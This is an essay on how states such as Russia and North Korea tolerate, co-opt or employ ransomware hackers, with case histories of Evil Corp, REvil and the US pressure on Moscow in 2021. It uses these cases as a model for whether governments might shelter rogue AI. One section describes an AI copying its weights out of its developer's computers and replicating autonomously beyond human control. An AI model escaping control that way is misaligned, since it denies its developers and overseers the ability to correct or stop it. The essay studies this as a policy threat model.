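# State tolerance of cybercriminals as a model for governments sheltering rogue AI

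## What it means for a government to shelter hackers or an AI system

A government tolerates cybercrime when it knows that hackers on its territory attack victims abroad, could stop them, and leaves them alone. Russia is the best-known example. North Korea goes further and employs its hackers. Both cases may help in thinking about the newer question of whether a government would protect an AI system that runs without its developer's permission. The host state is the country where the hackers or the AI system operate and whose government could act against them.

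Mikhail Matveev, known online as Wazawaka, is a good example of the Russian arrangement. US prosecutors called him "a central figure" in several ransomware operations, according to SC Media's *US charges, sanctions Russian ransomware operator who leaked stolen DC police data*. Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Matveev worked with three groups, Hive, LockBit and Babuk, which together hit 2,800 victims and took in more than $200 million. He made little effort to hide. SC Media reported that he cursed journalists in YouTube videos and held up a hand with a missing finger to prove who he was. According to the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2023), he explained his confidence by saying that local authorities would tolerate his crimes as long as he stayed loyal to Russia.

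Park Jin Hyok, by contrast, was employed by Chosun Expo, a company that began as a joint venture between the two Koreas and became a front for the North Korean government. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) recounts his case from a US criminal complaint. A manager oversaw the company's staff, and a separate political attaché watched them. The company also did ordinary programming for paying clients. US investigators tied Park to a wider conspiracy of hackers working for the government, which tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Five of the hackers' transfer orders went through, for a total of $81 million.

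North Korea gives its hackers a job and a cover, and gets stolen money and close control. Russia only has to hold back the police, and in return it asks hackers not to attack Russian targets. Karen Kazaryan, head of an industry-supported internet institute in Moscow, described the rule as "Just don't ever work against your country and businesses in this country" in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2021). The same report found no indication that the Russian government profits directly from ransomware, though Vladimir Putin may see the havoc as a strategic bonus. *Untangling the Russian web* (Sherman, 2022) adds that the hackers must also answer to the state when it asks.

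A government can also withdraw its protection. In 2024, Engadget's *Russia arrests ransomware attacker Wazawaka* relayed Russian reports that prosecutors in Kaliningrad had sent a malware case to court. The defendant was unnamed, but one anonymous source identified him as Matveev.

### How a ransomware business works

Different people usually do different parts of the work in a ransomware attack. Developers write the software that encrypts the victim's files. They also tend to run the website where the group negotiates with victims and publishes the data of those who refuse to pay. Affiliates are hackers who use the developers' tools to carry out attacks for a share of the ransom. Matveev used the term when he described files stolen from the Washington, D.C., police as "the property of the Babuk affiliate program".

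Some affiliates buy access to a network from an access broker. *Russian initial access broker helped ransomware gangs extort millions* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the case of Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who broke into corporate networks through weak points, sold the access to gangs and took a cut of the ransoms paid. The gangs also rent servers from bulletproof hosting firms, which ignore complaints and police requests. Money launderers turn the cryptocurrency from ransoms into money the criminals can spend.

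A large ransomware group can look much like a company. Help Net Security's *Conti ransomware gang member sentenced to 102 months in prison* (2026) reports prosecutors' description of one group linked to former members of the Conti gang. It had separate teams, an office for a time in St Petersburg, and companies in Russia, Europe and the United States that concealed its activity. One member, a Latvian living in Moscow named Deniss Zolotarjovs, was responsible for pressuring victims who were slow to pay. When a pediatric healthcare provider refused, he urged the others to leak or sell the children's health records. Many members were former Russian police and other law enforcement officers, who used their old connections to search government databases, intimidate critics and recruit.

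In the same case, thirteen of the victims reported losses of more than $56 million, but only about $2.8 million of that, roughly a twentieth, went to the gang as ransom. A host state that cares only about harm at home has little reason to consider either the victims' losses or the gang's income.

Foreign governments can act against each part of the trade. They can sanction a hacker, a step called designation, which freezes his assets and forbids dealings with him. Matveev's designation also covered ransoms, so an American victim who paid him risked a fine. Governments can also sanction firms that rent out servers, as they did with a Russian web hosting service (AP News, 2025). And they can charge someone and wait for him to travel. Italian authorities arrested Volkov and Georgian authorities arrested Zolotarjovs, and both men later received prison terms in the United States.

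Russian shelter stops at the Russian border. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) counted three such extraditions in about three months. Even so, Eckel writes in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* (the FSB is Russia's domestic security service) that it is relatively rare these days for a Russian hacker to end up in custody abroad. Perhaps the careful ones no longer holiday in countries where they might be arrested.

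### From inability to state service

A government can relate to the hackers on its soil in four ways. Inability means the government would stop them but lacks the police, laws or skill to do so. Tolerance means it knows of their activity and chooses not to stop it. Co-optation means it obtains services, information or money from hackers it does not formally employ. State service means the hackers are employees or soldiers who follow orders.

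In his book *Cyber Mercenaries*, which Mannan's article reviews, the political scientist Tim Maurer sorts largely the same relationships between states and hackers into three types, according to how much distance the state keeps. He summarized the types in an interview, Maurer and Farrell's *Don’t Believe What Putin Is Saying About ‘Patriotic’ Russian Hackers* (2017).

- **Delegation** is a tight leash. The standard example is the American security contractor, whose staff need clearances, work under close monitoring and face penalties if they stray.
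- **Orchestration** is looser. The state supplies money, tools or information to hackers who already share its goals, as Iran has done.
- **Sanctioning** here means approval, and has nothing to do with economic sanctions. The state gives no active support, but it knows what the hackers are doing and does nothing to stop them. Maurer puts Russia here.

Mannan gives three reasons why a government might passively tolerate hackers. A crackdown could be unpopular at home, the hackers may make the state look more powerful than it otherwise would, and passive tolerance is easier to defend abroad than active support. Closer ties also have benefits. Outside hackers often have skills that a government's own cyber units cannot recruit, and a hacker who works with the government is less likely to attack it. But the state also risks building up an agent that then acts against its wishes, which the literature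 calls the "Frankenstein problem".

Maurer's definition of a proxy requires an intermediary whom the state knowingly enables, so it excludes both governments that truly cannot act and ordinary state employees. Park's case is borderline. Mannan treats Chosun Expo as a proxy because the company kept some formal distance from the government. But Park was paid by a government front and worked under a political minder, so for an outsider trying to pressure him, he was in effect a state employee.

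Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) argued that policymakers often need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?", and that they can determine who is to blame without first identifying the attacking machines. His spectrum has ten categories, ranging from attacks that a government forbids and helps to stop to attacks that its own forces carry out together with outsiders. The table sets his categories and Maurer's beside the four relations, though the fit is rough.

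| Relation | Maurer's type | Healey's categories | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | None | State-prohibited-but-inadequate | The government shares what it knows, accepts help and arrests those it can find |
| Tolerance | Sanctioning | State-ignored, state-encouraged | The government has names and capable police, yet hackers with foreign targets stay free |
| Co-optation | Orchestration or delegation | State-shaped, state-coordinated, state-ordered | Tasks, tools, money or stolen files pass between hackers and officials |
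| State service | None | State-executed, state-integrated | Wages, ranks, supervisors and orders |

The table omits two of Healey's ten categories. State-prohibited attacks involve no shelter, and "state-rogue-conducted" attacks are carried out by government hackers acting without permission.

Who gets the blame depends on where one draws the line on this spectrum. The European think tank interface counts an operation as state-backed if it is at least "state-encouraged". By that standard, a government that merely ignores its hackers has not backed their operations, and Matveev's own account of his position would fall close to the line.

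To tell tolerance from inability, an outsider has to show that the government knew about the hackers and could have acted. The case of Roman Seleznev, a Russian dealer in stolen payment cards, comes close to showing that the government knew. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) recounts that American agents went to Moscow in 2009 and gave the FSB his online identity. A month later he announced his retirement and deleted his profiles, then started again under new names. US prosecutors thought the FSB had probably tipped him off. In the Maurer and Farrell interview, Maurer said hackers and security researchers in Ukraine had told him in 2015 that some Russian hackers were moving to Southeast Asia and elsewhere so that they could worry less about the FSB turning up at the door. This suggests that the FSB could find hackers in Russia and act against them.

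An individual officer can also sell tolerance for his own profit. A Russian court convicted a security service major named Tsaregorodtsev over bribes from hackers and fined him 320 million rubles, about $3.5 million. His lawyers argued that he never delivered the protection and so had committed fraud rather than bribery. The Atlantic Council describes such bribes as a "tax" of sorts for turning a blind eye. From the outside, this corruption looks the same as a policy of tolerance, but pressure on the Kremlin might do little to stop it.

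Co-optation leaves different traces, such as activity with no obvious criminal profit. Evgeniy Bogachev built GameOver Zeus, a network of between 500,000 and a million infected computers, to steal banking details. According to reporting cited by Recorded Future, Russian intelligence services also used it to search infected American machines for documents containing the words "top secret" or "Department of Defense".

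One operation can also involve more than one kind of relation between hackers and the state. A 2017 US indictment over the theft of Yahoo account data named Dmitry Dokuchaev, an FSB major. He was in state service, even though he had reportedly joined the FSB under threat of prosecution for his own card fraud. He allegedly worked with Alexsey Belan, a wanted criminal. Belan's role counts as co-optation, because the FSB did not formally employ him and he was free to make money on the side from spam and credit card fraud.

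Analysts with the same facts still disagree about how closely a state was involved in an attack. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue, cyberattacks knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and government sites offline. Maurer read this as sanctioning, in that a pro-Russian youth movement acted and Moscow knowingly let it. Recorded Future classifies it under "indirect affiliations", a closer tie than tacit agreement, and quotes an Estonian official who said the Kremlin orchestrated the attack and criminal gangs then joined in.

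A government's refusal to extradite hackers can be weak evidence that it is sheltering them. *Scenario 14*, a legal exercise by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), describes a hypothetical government that praises a group of ransomware hackers and will not extradite them. Its constitution forbids it to extradite any citizen, so the refusal alone reveals little about its relationship with the hackers. Whether it prosecutes them at home would reveal more.

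Much of the public detail comes from American indictments, which no court tests while the accused stays in Russia. Maurer writes on the political science site Good Authority that one reason the indictments are so detailed is that hackers whom the United States can't arrest have little to fear and can be careless. Shelter therefore makes hackers easier to identify.

### Which AI systems a government could shelter

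A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model, and each running copy is called an instance. An instance is unauthorized if the developer has not permitted it. Three situations are easy to confuse.

In one case, people steal a copy of an AI system's weights and run it for their own ends, perhaps for fraud or hacking. The host state is then dealing with a familiar kind of actor, a group of criminals with a valuable tool, even if the system is new.

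In another, no person controls the copy, which makes it a rogue AI in the strict sense. This might happen if an AI system copied itself out of its developer's computers, or if criminals lost control of a copy they had stolen. To last, it would probably need to be capable of autonomous replication, which means copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running without human help.

The remaining case is a system that a government runs for official purposes. The system may be dangerous, and the government may even have stolen its weights, but a government does not shelter what it operates, just as North Korea does not shelter Park. It can shelter only a stolen copy in private hands or a rogue AI. If officials lost control of their own system and then chose to leave it running, however, they would be sheltering a rogue AI that they had made themselves.

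Many features of the hacker cases would plausibly carry over to a stolen copy of an AI system in private hands. The operators have homes and bank accounts, they need someone to rent them chips, and the FSB's usual offer to a talented criminal, which Recorded Future sums up as prison or a paycheck, would work on them too. Most of this is in doubt for a rogue AI, because there is nobody to jail or to arrest at an airport. The host state could still cut the power to machines on its territory, if it could find them, but copies might also be running in other countries. The Russian arrangement also depends on the hackers' promise to leave the host's own country alone, and it is unclear whether a system that no person controls could keep such a promise.

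## How Russia's arrangement with its hackers formed, to 2020

Russia's arrangement with its hackers seems to have grown out of several largely unrelated conditions, and there is no sign that anyone in Moscow planned it. The usual account starts with the labour market: Russia produced many skilled programmers but had few well-paid jobs for them, while stealing from rich foreigners paid very well. Recorded Future, citing the investigative outlet Meduza, quotes an FSB officer as saying that recruiters took notice once "the first technical college student from a humble background brought a Ferrari" onto the streets of Moscow.

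Sergei Mikhailov, then deputy head of the FSB's Center for Information Security, admitted in the early 2010s that the agency did not have enough technical experts. In a 2019 book by the journalist Daniil Turovsky, an unnamed hacker said the center brought in outsiders and hid some in safe houses. Officers therefore had a practical reason to want talented criminals kept out of prison.

Russian law made it easy to leave hackers alone. According to The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy*, the constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and the FSB has no formal power to investigate crimes committed on foreign territory. If a Muscovite empties a Pittsburgh company's bank account, American police cannot arrest him in Russia and no Russian victim asks the Moscow police to open a case, so nothing happens unless a Russian official decides to act.

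Hackers could also pay officials not to act. Gemini Advisory, a firm that tracks payment card fraud, wrote that political ties in Russia bring "a level of immunity", and that a key step in forming them is finding a politician who takes bribes. Sometimes the favour to an official was a job. Pavel Vrublevsky co-founded ChronoPay, an online payments company with links to the spam trade. An investigator said that an interior ministry official named Maltsev had been involved in a criminal case in which Vrublevsky was a witness, and later left the ministry to work in ChronoPay's security service. Maltsev then qualified as a lawyer and helped to defend Vrublevsky in court. Ilya Ponomarev, a member of the Russian parliament, said nobody could work in the payments market without cover from the interior ministry or the FSB. He added that having protection was different from being an agent, which is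 roughly the distinction between tolerance and co-optation.

In the 2000s, Russian and American police met regularly and shared cybercrime investigations. Andrei Soldatov, a Russian journalist who writes about the security services, thinks Moscow cooperated because it feared that hackers would get out of control. By the mid-2010s the Americans had lost confidence in their Russian partners. Milan Patel, a former technology chief of the FBI's cyber division, said suspects would disappear after a tip-off and turn up later working for the Russian government. "We basically helped the FSB identify talent", he said. Patel gives only the American side, but the warning that Roman Seleznev apparently received in 2009 is consistent with his account.

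Russia also tried to get hackers back when other countries caught them. US Secret Service agents arrested Seleznev on holiday in the Maldives in 2014, and the Russian embassy in Washington called it a kidnapping. An American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison. In 2017, Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange popular with criminals. Russian authorities quickly opened their own case and asked Greece to send him to Moscow rather than the United States. Russia had already made a competing request for Evgeny Nikulin, who was accused of stealing user data from LinkedIn, but the Czech Republic handed him to the United States in 2018.

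### The rule against Russian targets

The rule against attacking Russia usually also covered most of the other former Soviet republics. A Russian victim could complain to police who had the power to arrest the hacker. The rule presumably extended to the neighbouring states because many Russian-speaking hackers lived or travelled in them and because the police there had working ties with Moscow.

Hackers did much of the enforcement themselves. Russian-language forums, where they sold tools and looked for partners, commonly banned work against targets in the region. A member who broke the ban could lose his account, and with it the reputation that brought him customers. Some developers built the same rule into their malware, which checked the computer's languages before doing any damage and stopped if it found Russian or the language of a protected neighbour. The check was crude, since it would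 spare a Russian speaker in New York and might not protect a Moscow office whose machines ran in English. But it gave developers who rented their software to affiliates they had never met an easy precaution against an affiliate hitting a banned target by mistake.

Hackers also had to assume that the FSB was watching the forums. Mikhailov said the agency monitored some of them through informants, but denied that it had its own officers there. The informants alone would have given the FSB plenty of names. Vrublevsky claimed that Dmitry Dokuchaev, the FSB major later charged in the Yahoo case, effectively owned several of the largest forums. Vrublevsky had a grudge, because Mikhailov, who was Dokuchaev's superior, had testified against him in court.

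Vrublevsky's own conviction shows what could happen to someone who caused trouble at home. He had hired the operators of a botnet, a network of infected computers, to flood a rival payments company with traffic. The attack stopped Aeroflot, the state airline, from selling tickets for several days, and in 2013 a Russian court sentenced him to two and a half years. The authorities also arrested Konstantin Kozlovsky, the leader of the Lurk group, in 2016. Unlike most large gangs, Lurk mainly robbed Russians.

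Kozlovsky has since said he was working for the FSB all along. By his account, officers seized him in 2008, held him for two days without food in a room three metres square, and made him choose between working for them and prison. He says Dokuchaev then ordered Lurk's attacks inside Russia. Nobody has confirmed this, and Kozlovsky is a poor witness. He also claims that FSB employees supervised the creation of WannaCry, a worm that Western governments attribute to North Korea.

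The reason for Alexey Stroganov's arrest is less clear. He was reputedly Russia's most senior dealer in stolen payment cards. He had a friend in parliament, and his lawyers had used awards from Putin and the head of the FSB to shield him from prosecution. But in March 2020 the FSB arrested him with a ring of some 30 people across 11 regions, and seized more than $1 million in cash along with gold bars and weapons. Russian media reported that the ring sold card data stolen from Russians as well as foreigners, which would mean the FSB was simply enforcing the rule against targeting Russians. Recorded Future suspects he was arrested because he had embarrassed people close to the president by publicly associating himself with Putin's judo gym. An unnamed hacker, who admitted he was guessing, told Meduza that the ring had either hit Russian targets, perhaps through partners it did not control,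 or refused to carry out a task for the FSB.

This uncertainty probably made hackers more careful. The FSB could keep the threat credible with only a few arrests, because every hacker who stole abroad had already committed crimes for which Russia could jail him, and he could not be sure what else might get him arrested. A hacker in that position also has trouble refusing an officer who asks for a favour.

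How safe neighbouring countries were from Russian hackers depended on their relations with Moscow. According to Recorded Future's confidential sources, Russian intelligence agencies set up a forum around the time of the war with Georgia in the late 2000s to draw criminals into attacks on Georgian targets, though the forum was never very active. In 2014, as Russia backed the fighting in Ukraine, the spammer Pyotr Levashov offered a 30 percent discount on spam sent to Ukraine and to countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia.

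### Bogachev and the Yahoo officers

The criminal side of Evgeniy Bogachev's botnet, GameOver Zeus, is well documented. The 2014 US indictment charges him over both the botnet and CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program that infected more than 234,000 computers. By one estimate, its victims paid over $27 million in the first two months.

Bogachev's link to Russian intelligence is less certain. Security researchers who studied the network published samples of its searches for secret documents, which had no obvious use to a bank thief. But the searches alone don't show who ordered them, and Bogachev could in principle have been collecting documents to sell. Ukraine's interior ministry, which was not a neutral source, said he worked under the supervision of a special FSB unit. Austin Berglas, a former FBI cyber investigator, also believed Bogachev was acting on orders from the intelligence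 services. Recorded Future considers the link likely but says it can't confirm it.

There is better evidence that Russia protected him. American officials had given the FSB his online name, but he lived openly and in luxury in Anapa, on the Black Sea. Unnamed officials said he had a yacht and three Russian passports in different names. Recorded Future's sources also said Russia may have joined the international operation to take down GameOver Zeus in 2014 and then pulled out at the last minute.

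In 2017, US prosecutors charged Dokuchaev and a second FSB officer, Igor Sushchin, with directing criminal hackers who broke into 500 million Yahoo accounts. According to the FBI, Dokuchaev conspired from 2014 to 2016 to "protect, direct, facilitate, and pay criminal hackers", among them Alexsey Belan. The charges against the two officers remain allegations.

By the time of the indictment, Dokuchaev was already in a Russian jail on a treason charge. Russian prosecutors accused him, Mikhailov and former police officer Ruslan Stoyanov of giving the Americans information about a hacker, whom Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty identified as Vrublevsky. Dokuchaev made a deal and received six years. Mikhailov received 22 years, almost nine times Vrublevsky's sentence for the attack that stopped Aeroflot's ticket sales. The trial was closed, so outsiders can't judge the evidence, but any officer tempted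 to help the FBI would have noticed the sentences.

Stoyanov, who had also worked for the security company Kaspersky, published a warning after his conviction. In the worst case, he wrote, Russia would let criminals steal abroad in exchange for intelligence, and would end up with a class of "patriotic thieves". The less able among them would fail against foreign banks and then turn on Russian ones. Stoyanov had a strong motive to attack the people who had jailed him, but he identified a weakness in the arrangement, which rewards people for learning to rob banks and then relies on fear to keep them from robbing Russian ones.

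### Evil Corp

Evil Corp, a Moscow gang, had the closest known ties to the Russian state of any large cybercrime group, and Western officials told The Record that it was an exception. Its founder, Maksim Yakubets, probably entered cybercrime around 2007, according to *Evil Corp* (2024), a history of the group that the UK National Crime Agency (NCA) published with the FBI and the Australian police. By 2009 he was working with Bogachev and with Vitaly Kovalev, later a senior member of the Trickbot group. They used Zeus, malware that captured victims' bank passwords and then sent the money to accounts the thieves controlled. Yakubets managed the people who moved the stolen money. In 2009 his crew took $415,000 from the treasury of Bullitt County, Kentucky.

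In total, the Zeus scheme tried to steal about $220 million and took an estimated $70 million, Benczkowski said in *Assistant Attorney General Brian A. Benczkowski Delivers Remarks at the Yakubets Press Conference* (2019). Many of the victims were small and medium-sized businesses, whose accounts usually lack the legal protection consumers have. The thieves also took tens of thousands of dollars from an order of Franciscan sisters.

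In 2014 Yakubets and his deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, created the banking malware Dridex with other veterans of an earlier gang. They registered the domain Ev17corp.biz to coordinate the work, which gave Evil Corp its name, and they rented parts of their botnet to affiliates. American and British investigators disabled the botnet in 2015, but the gang's members remained free in Moscow, and SecurityWeek reported that they were stealing again "within weeks". In 2017 the gang began to use Dridex to install ransomware called BitPaymer on the networks of large organizations.

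The gang was largely a family business. Yakubets worked with his father, Viktor, who had a history of money laundering, and with his brother and two cousins. Members worked from premises in Moscow, including two cafés, and went on holiday together with their wives and girlfriends. The NCA thinks their skill at laundering money mattered at least as much as their software. It estimates that the gang extorted $300 million over a decade or more.

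Yakubets also worked for the state. In 2019 the US Treasury said that he was working for the FSB as of 2017 and had orders to obtain confidential documents by hacking. It also said that by April 2018 he was applying for a licence to handle classified Russian information. In 2024 the NCA wrote that Russian intelligence services had tasked the gang before 2019 with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. It said Yakubets was the main contact and had built or tried to build relationships with the FSB, the foreign intelligence service (SVR) and military intelligence (GRU).

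No court has tested these claims, and the NCA names no target or operation. It says it drew on police intelligence, official assessments, reporting from private companies and public sources, but it published little of this material. The American and British accounts agree, but the two governments worked the case together, so neither account independently confirms the other. Both accounts describe co-optation, in which Yakubets ran his own business and kept the proceeds while the state gave him tasks on the side.

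His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, helped to make these connections. Benderskiy is a former senior officer of Vympel, an FSB special forces unit, and now runs organizations that carry its name. The investigative group Bellingcat has linked him to the murder of Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a former Chechen commander, in a Berlin park in 2019. According to the NCA, Benderskiy introduced the gang to intelligence officials. After the American sanctions, he gave its senior members security and made sure that Russian authorities did not pursue them. Britain sanctioned him for providing "both political and physical protection", according to a notice from the Turks and Caicos Islands Financial Services Commission (2024).

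If that account is right, the gang's leaders believed that some part of the Russian state might come after them, perhaps an honest prosecutor or a rival official who wanted a share of the money. Their shelter looked like a single state policy from abroad, but it may have depended on one well-connected relative.

### What the 2019 designation changed

On 5 December 2019 the US Treasury froze the assets of Yakubets, his associate Igor Turashev, 15 other people and seven organizations, according to PBS's *2 Russians charged in multimillion dollar malware scheme*. The same day, US prosecutors charged Yakubets and Turashev with hacking and bank fraud, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's capture or conviction. That was the largest reward anyone had offered for a cybercriminal at the time, according to Courthouse News Service.

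Sanctions can hurt a ransomware gang even if it keeps no money in American banks, because American victims who pay a sanctioned gang risk a fine. Their insurers and lawyers will want to know who is behind an attack before anyone pays, so Evil Corp had good reason to hide its identity.

Evil Corp kept collecting ransoms after the designation by changing the name of its ransomware. In mid-2020 it began to use WastedLocker, which investigators soon traced to the gang. Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw followed over the next year or so, all built on similar code. A new name let victims believe, or at least claim, that they were paying somebody else. One Phoenix Locker attack brought in $40 million, which was then the largest ransom on record and more than half of what prosecutors thought the whole Zeus scheme had stolen.

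From 2022 some of the remaining members worked under another group's name. *Russian ransomware gang worked with Kremlin spies, UK says* (The Star, 2024) reports that the NCA identified Ryzhenkov as an affiliate of LockBit, where he called himself "Beverley". Using LockBit's tools was a better disguise than writing new software, because many unrelated criminals used them too. Ryzhenkov, the deputy head of what had been one of the most powerful gangs in the business, was now paying someone else a share of his ransoms.

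The NCA believes the 2019 measures seriously damaged the gang. It says they caused mistrust and paranoia, and that members abandoned their online accounts and restricted their movements. The gang gave up Dridex, its influence declined, and many of its original members are thought to have left. But the NCA was judging an action it had helped prepare, and it published no figures for the gang's income before and after.

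Some of the decline had other causes. Yakubets and Turashev had begun to fall out in mid-2019, months before the designation made their quarrel worse, and Turashev left to run his own ransomware operation, DoppelPaymer. On the day of the designation, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp*, the Treasury also released previously unreported technical signs by which banks could recognize the Dridex malware. This less noticed step may have contributed to the end of Dridex.

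The designation probably made Evil Corp smaller, more cautious and less profitable than it would otherwise have been. It did not stop the ransoms, and it had no visible effect on Moscow's willingness to shelter the gang. In December 2022, three years after the United States charged him, Turashev and his company took third place in a programming contest run by the Wagner mercenary group. Yakubets had a job at a Russian engineering corporation, and the US Treasury called that job a cover for his crimes, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US sanctions Russia-based cybercrime group Evil Corp*.

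In October 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia took further action against Evil Corp. The UK government's *UK sanctions members of notorious ‘Evil Corp’ cyber-crime gang* (2024) listed 16 people, including Yakubets, whom Britain had not sanctioned in the nearly five years since the American designation. The US Treasury sanctioned seven more people and two entities, and American prosecutors charged Ryzhenkov over the BitPaymer attacks. The NCA's history of the gang, published the same day, made Benderskiy's role public. The new sanctions also covered Benderskiy, who is accused of protecting the hackers. He does not appear to hold any official post, so Moscow can still treat his help as a family matter.

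## Washington asks Moscow to act, 2021 to early 2022

The 2019 sanctions put pressure on the members of Evil Corp. In 2021, after ransomware had stopped a major fuel pipeline and several American meat plants, President Joe Biden also pressed the Russian government, which sheltered such gangs. His officials gave Moscow information about particular hackers and asked it to act. This episode is the clearest test of whether a host state will move against its hackers because another government asks.

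### A pipeline, a meat company and a summit

On 7 May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which delivers an estimated 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021). The ransomware did not reach the systems that control the flow of fuel, but the company shut the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading. The shutdown caused fuel shortages, which drivers made worse by panic buying.

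Colonial paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. A month later, American officials seized 63.7 of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. Bitcoin transfers appear on a public ledger, so investigators could trace the ransom from address to address until it reached one for which the FBI had the private key, which works much like a password. Officials have not explained how the FBI got the key. The seizure recovered 85 percent of the coins but only about half of their original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had dropped.

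A few weeks after the Colonial attack, REvil, another Russian-language group that rented its ransomware to affiliates, hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor. JBS had to close its US beef plants and paid $11 million, according to *The Biden Administration Cracks Down on Ransomware* (2022), a survey in the American Journal of International Law. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that IBM researchers estimated REvil had earned more than $120 million in 2020.

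Biden did not accuse the Russian government of carrying out either attack. After Colonial he said he did not believe Moscow was involved, but that the criminals lived in Russia and responsible countries had to act against them. His press secretary, Jen Psaki, repeated the second point before his summit with Vladimir Putin (Strohm and Westin, 2021, *Biden will ask Putin to take action against Russia’s ransomware criminals*). This position let Putin arrest hackers without admitting wrongdoing by his government.

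The two presidents met in Geneva on 16 June. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, from energy to water, that should be off limits to attack. They agreed that experts from both countries would discuss what was off limits and follow up on specific cases. Biden said he also asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and that Putin said it would matter. S&P Global (2021) reported that Putin denied any Russian government involvement in the Colonial attack.

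Biden told reporters that he had made no threats, but said the United States would respond "with cyber" if Russia violated these basic norms. He also set a test for the talks, saying it would be clear within six months to a year whether Russia was acting against ransomware criminals on its territory.

Honouring the list would have required less of Moscow than making arrests. Moscow would only have had to give some American targets the protection that Russian companies already had, which it could have done with a few warnings and without jailing anyone. But hackers can take a list of protected sectors as permission to attack everything else.

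Some hackers did become more careful. Two major Russian-language forums, Exploit and XSS, banned ransomware topics, probably because of American pressure, according to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0* (2023). The trade continued there under other names, such as the sale of access to company networks. Recorded Future also writes that DarkSide, REvil and a third group, Avaddon, stopped extorting victims shortly before the summit or within days of it, though any pause by REvil was brief.

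### Kaseya and the July call

On 2 July REvil attacked Kaseya, a Florida company whose software other firms use to manage their clients' computers. The gang reached as many as 1,500 businesses by breaking into this one supplier, according to Good Morning America's *In hour-long call, Biden discusses ransomware with Putin after another massive attack*. The gang demanded $70 million. Kaseya refused to pay and later got a decryption key from what it called a "trusted third party".

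According to CyberScoop's *White House rebukes ransomware gang*, Psaki said that if the Russian government "cannot or will not" act against the criminals, the United States would act or reserve the right to. Her phrase covered both inability and tolerance, so Washington did not have to prove which one explained Russia's inaction.

Biden called Putin on 9 July. He told reporters afterwards that he expected Russia to act, even on attacks the state had not sponsored, "if we give them enough information to act on who that is", according to PBS's *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals*. Once the FSB had names, it could no longer say it did not know who the hackers were.

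The two governments then disagreed about whether the Americans had asked for anything. The Kremlin said it had received no official requests from US law enforcement, according to CyberScoop's *Biden again urges Putin to disrupt ransomware gangs operating inside Russia*. An unnamed official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on President Biden's Call* (2021) that the United States had made "multiple specific requests" through official channels. Both statements could be accurate if American diplomats had passed on the names and the Kremlin was counting only formal requests for legal assistance, since a government that does not want to act can always object to the form of a request.

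Four days after the call, REvil's websites went offline. An American official would not say whether the United States was involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to offer $10-million rewards for help in identifying, thwarting cyberattacks* (2021). Moscow might have told the gang to shut down, or its members might have decided to stop operating for a while after an attack that drew two presidents' attention. The gang was active again by September.

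Meanwhile the experts met several times. In October, on the White House's *Background Press Call on the Virtual Counter-Ransomware Initiative Meeting* (2021), an official described "frank and professional exchanges" and said the Americans had shared information about specific criminals in Russia. The official mentioned some "initial steps" by Russia but would not identify them.

On 29 September 2021, however, the FSB detained Ilya Sachkov, the founder of the security company Group-IB, on a treason charge. Sachkov had publicly criticized Russia's attitude to ransomware and speculated that the FSB was protecting Maksim Yakubets of Evil Corp. Bloomberg's sources said the charge concerned a separate incident from 2014, and the arrest may have had little to do with the talks. But anyone in Russia who might have helped the Americans with a ransomware case had already seen Sergei Mikhailov and Ruslan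 Stoyanov go to prison for allegedly passing information to the United States.

### What the United States did on its own

The United States also acted against the ransomware gang REvil without relying on Russian help. *The Biden Administration Cracks Down on Ransomware* summarizes a Washington Post account of the operation. A foreign government hacked the gang's servers in the summer of 2021. In October, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, worked with the FBI to divert traffic away from REvil's website, so the gang lost the platform it used to extort victims. After discovering that someone had broken into the server, one of its leaders wrote, "Good luck everyone, I'm taking off," and REvil shut down again.

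The US Treasury targeted exchanges where criminals converted ransoms into ordinary money. In September 2021 it imposed its first sanctions on a cryptocurrency exchange, Suex. It said Suex had handled the proceeds of at least eight kinds of ransomware, and that illicit actors accounted for more than 40 percent of its known transactions. In November it sanctioned a second exchange, Chatex, which it said had direct ties to Suex. These sanctions could hurt a gang even if Moscow kept protecting its members, though the gang could look for another exchange.

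On 8 November US prosecutors made public the charges they had brought in August against two alleged REvil affiliates. Polish authorities arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian accused of the Kaseya attack, and later sent him to the United States. The Americans could not arrest Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian, but they seized $6.1 million that they traced to ransom payments.

In July, the State Department also offered up to $10 million for information about hackers, but only those working at the direction or under the control of a foreign government. That offer was poorly suited to criminals whom Russia merely tolerated. In November, the department offered up to $10 million for information about the leaders of DarkSide, whether or not they worked for a government, and made a similar offer for REvil.

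In October the White House also brought together more than 30 countries and the European Union in the Counter Ransomware Initiative. They discussed how to trace ransom payments, disrupt gangs and use diplomacy against safe havens. The White House did not invite Russia. The official who briefed reporters mentioned scheduling and logistics, and pointed out that Washington and Moscow had their own channel. Russia was also the main state hosting the gangs, so its presence would have made it awkward to discuss how to hold such states accountable.

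### The arrests of 14 January 2022

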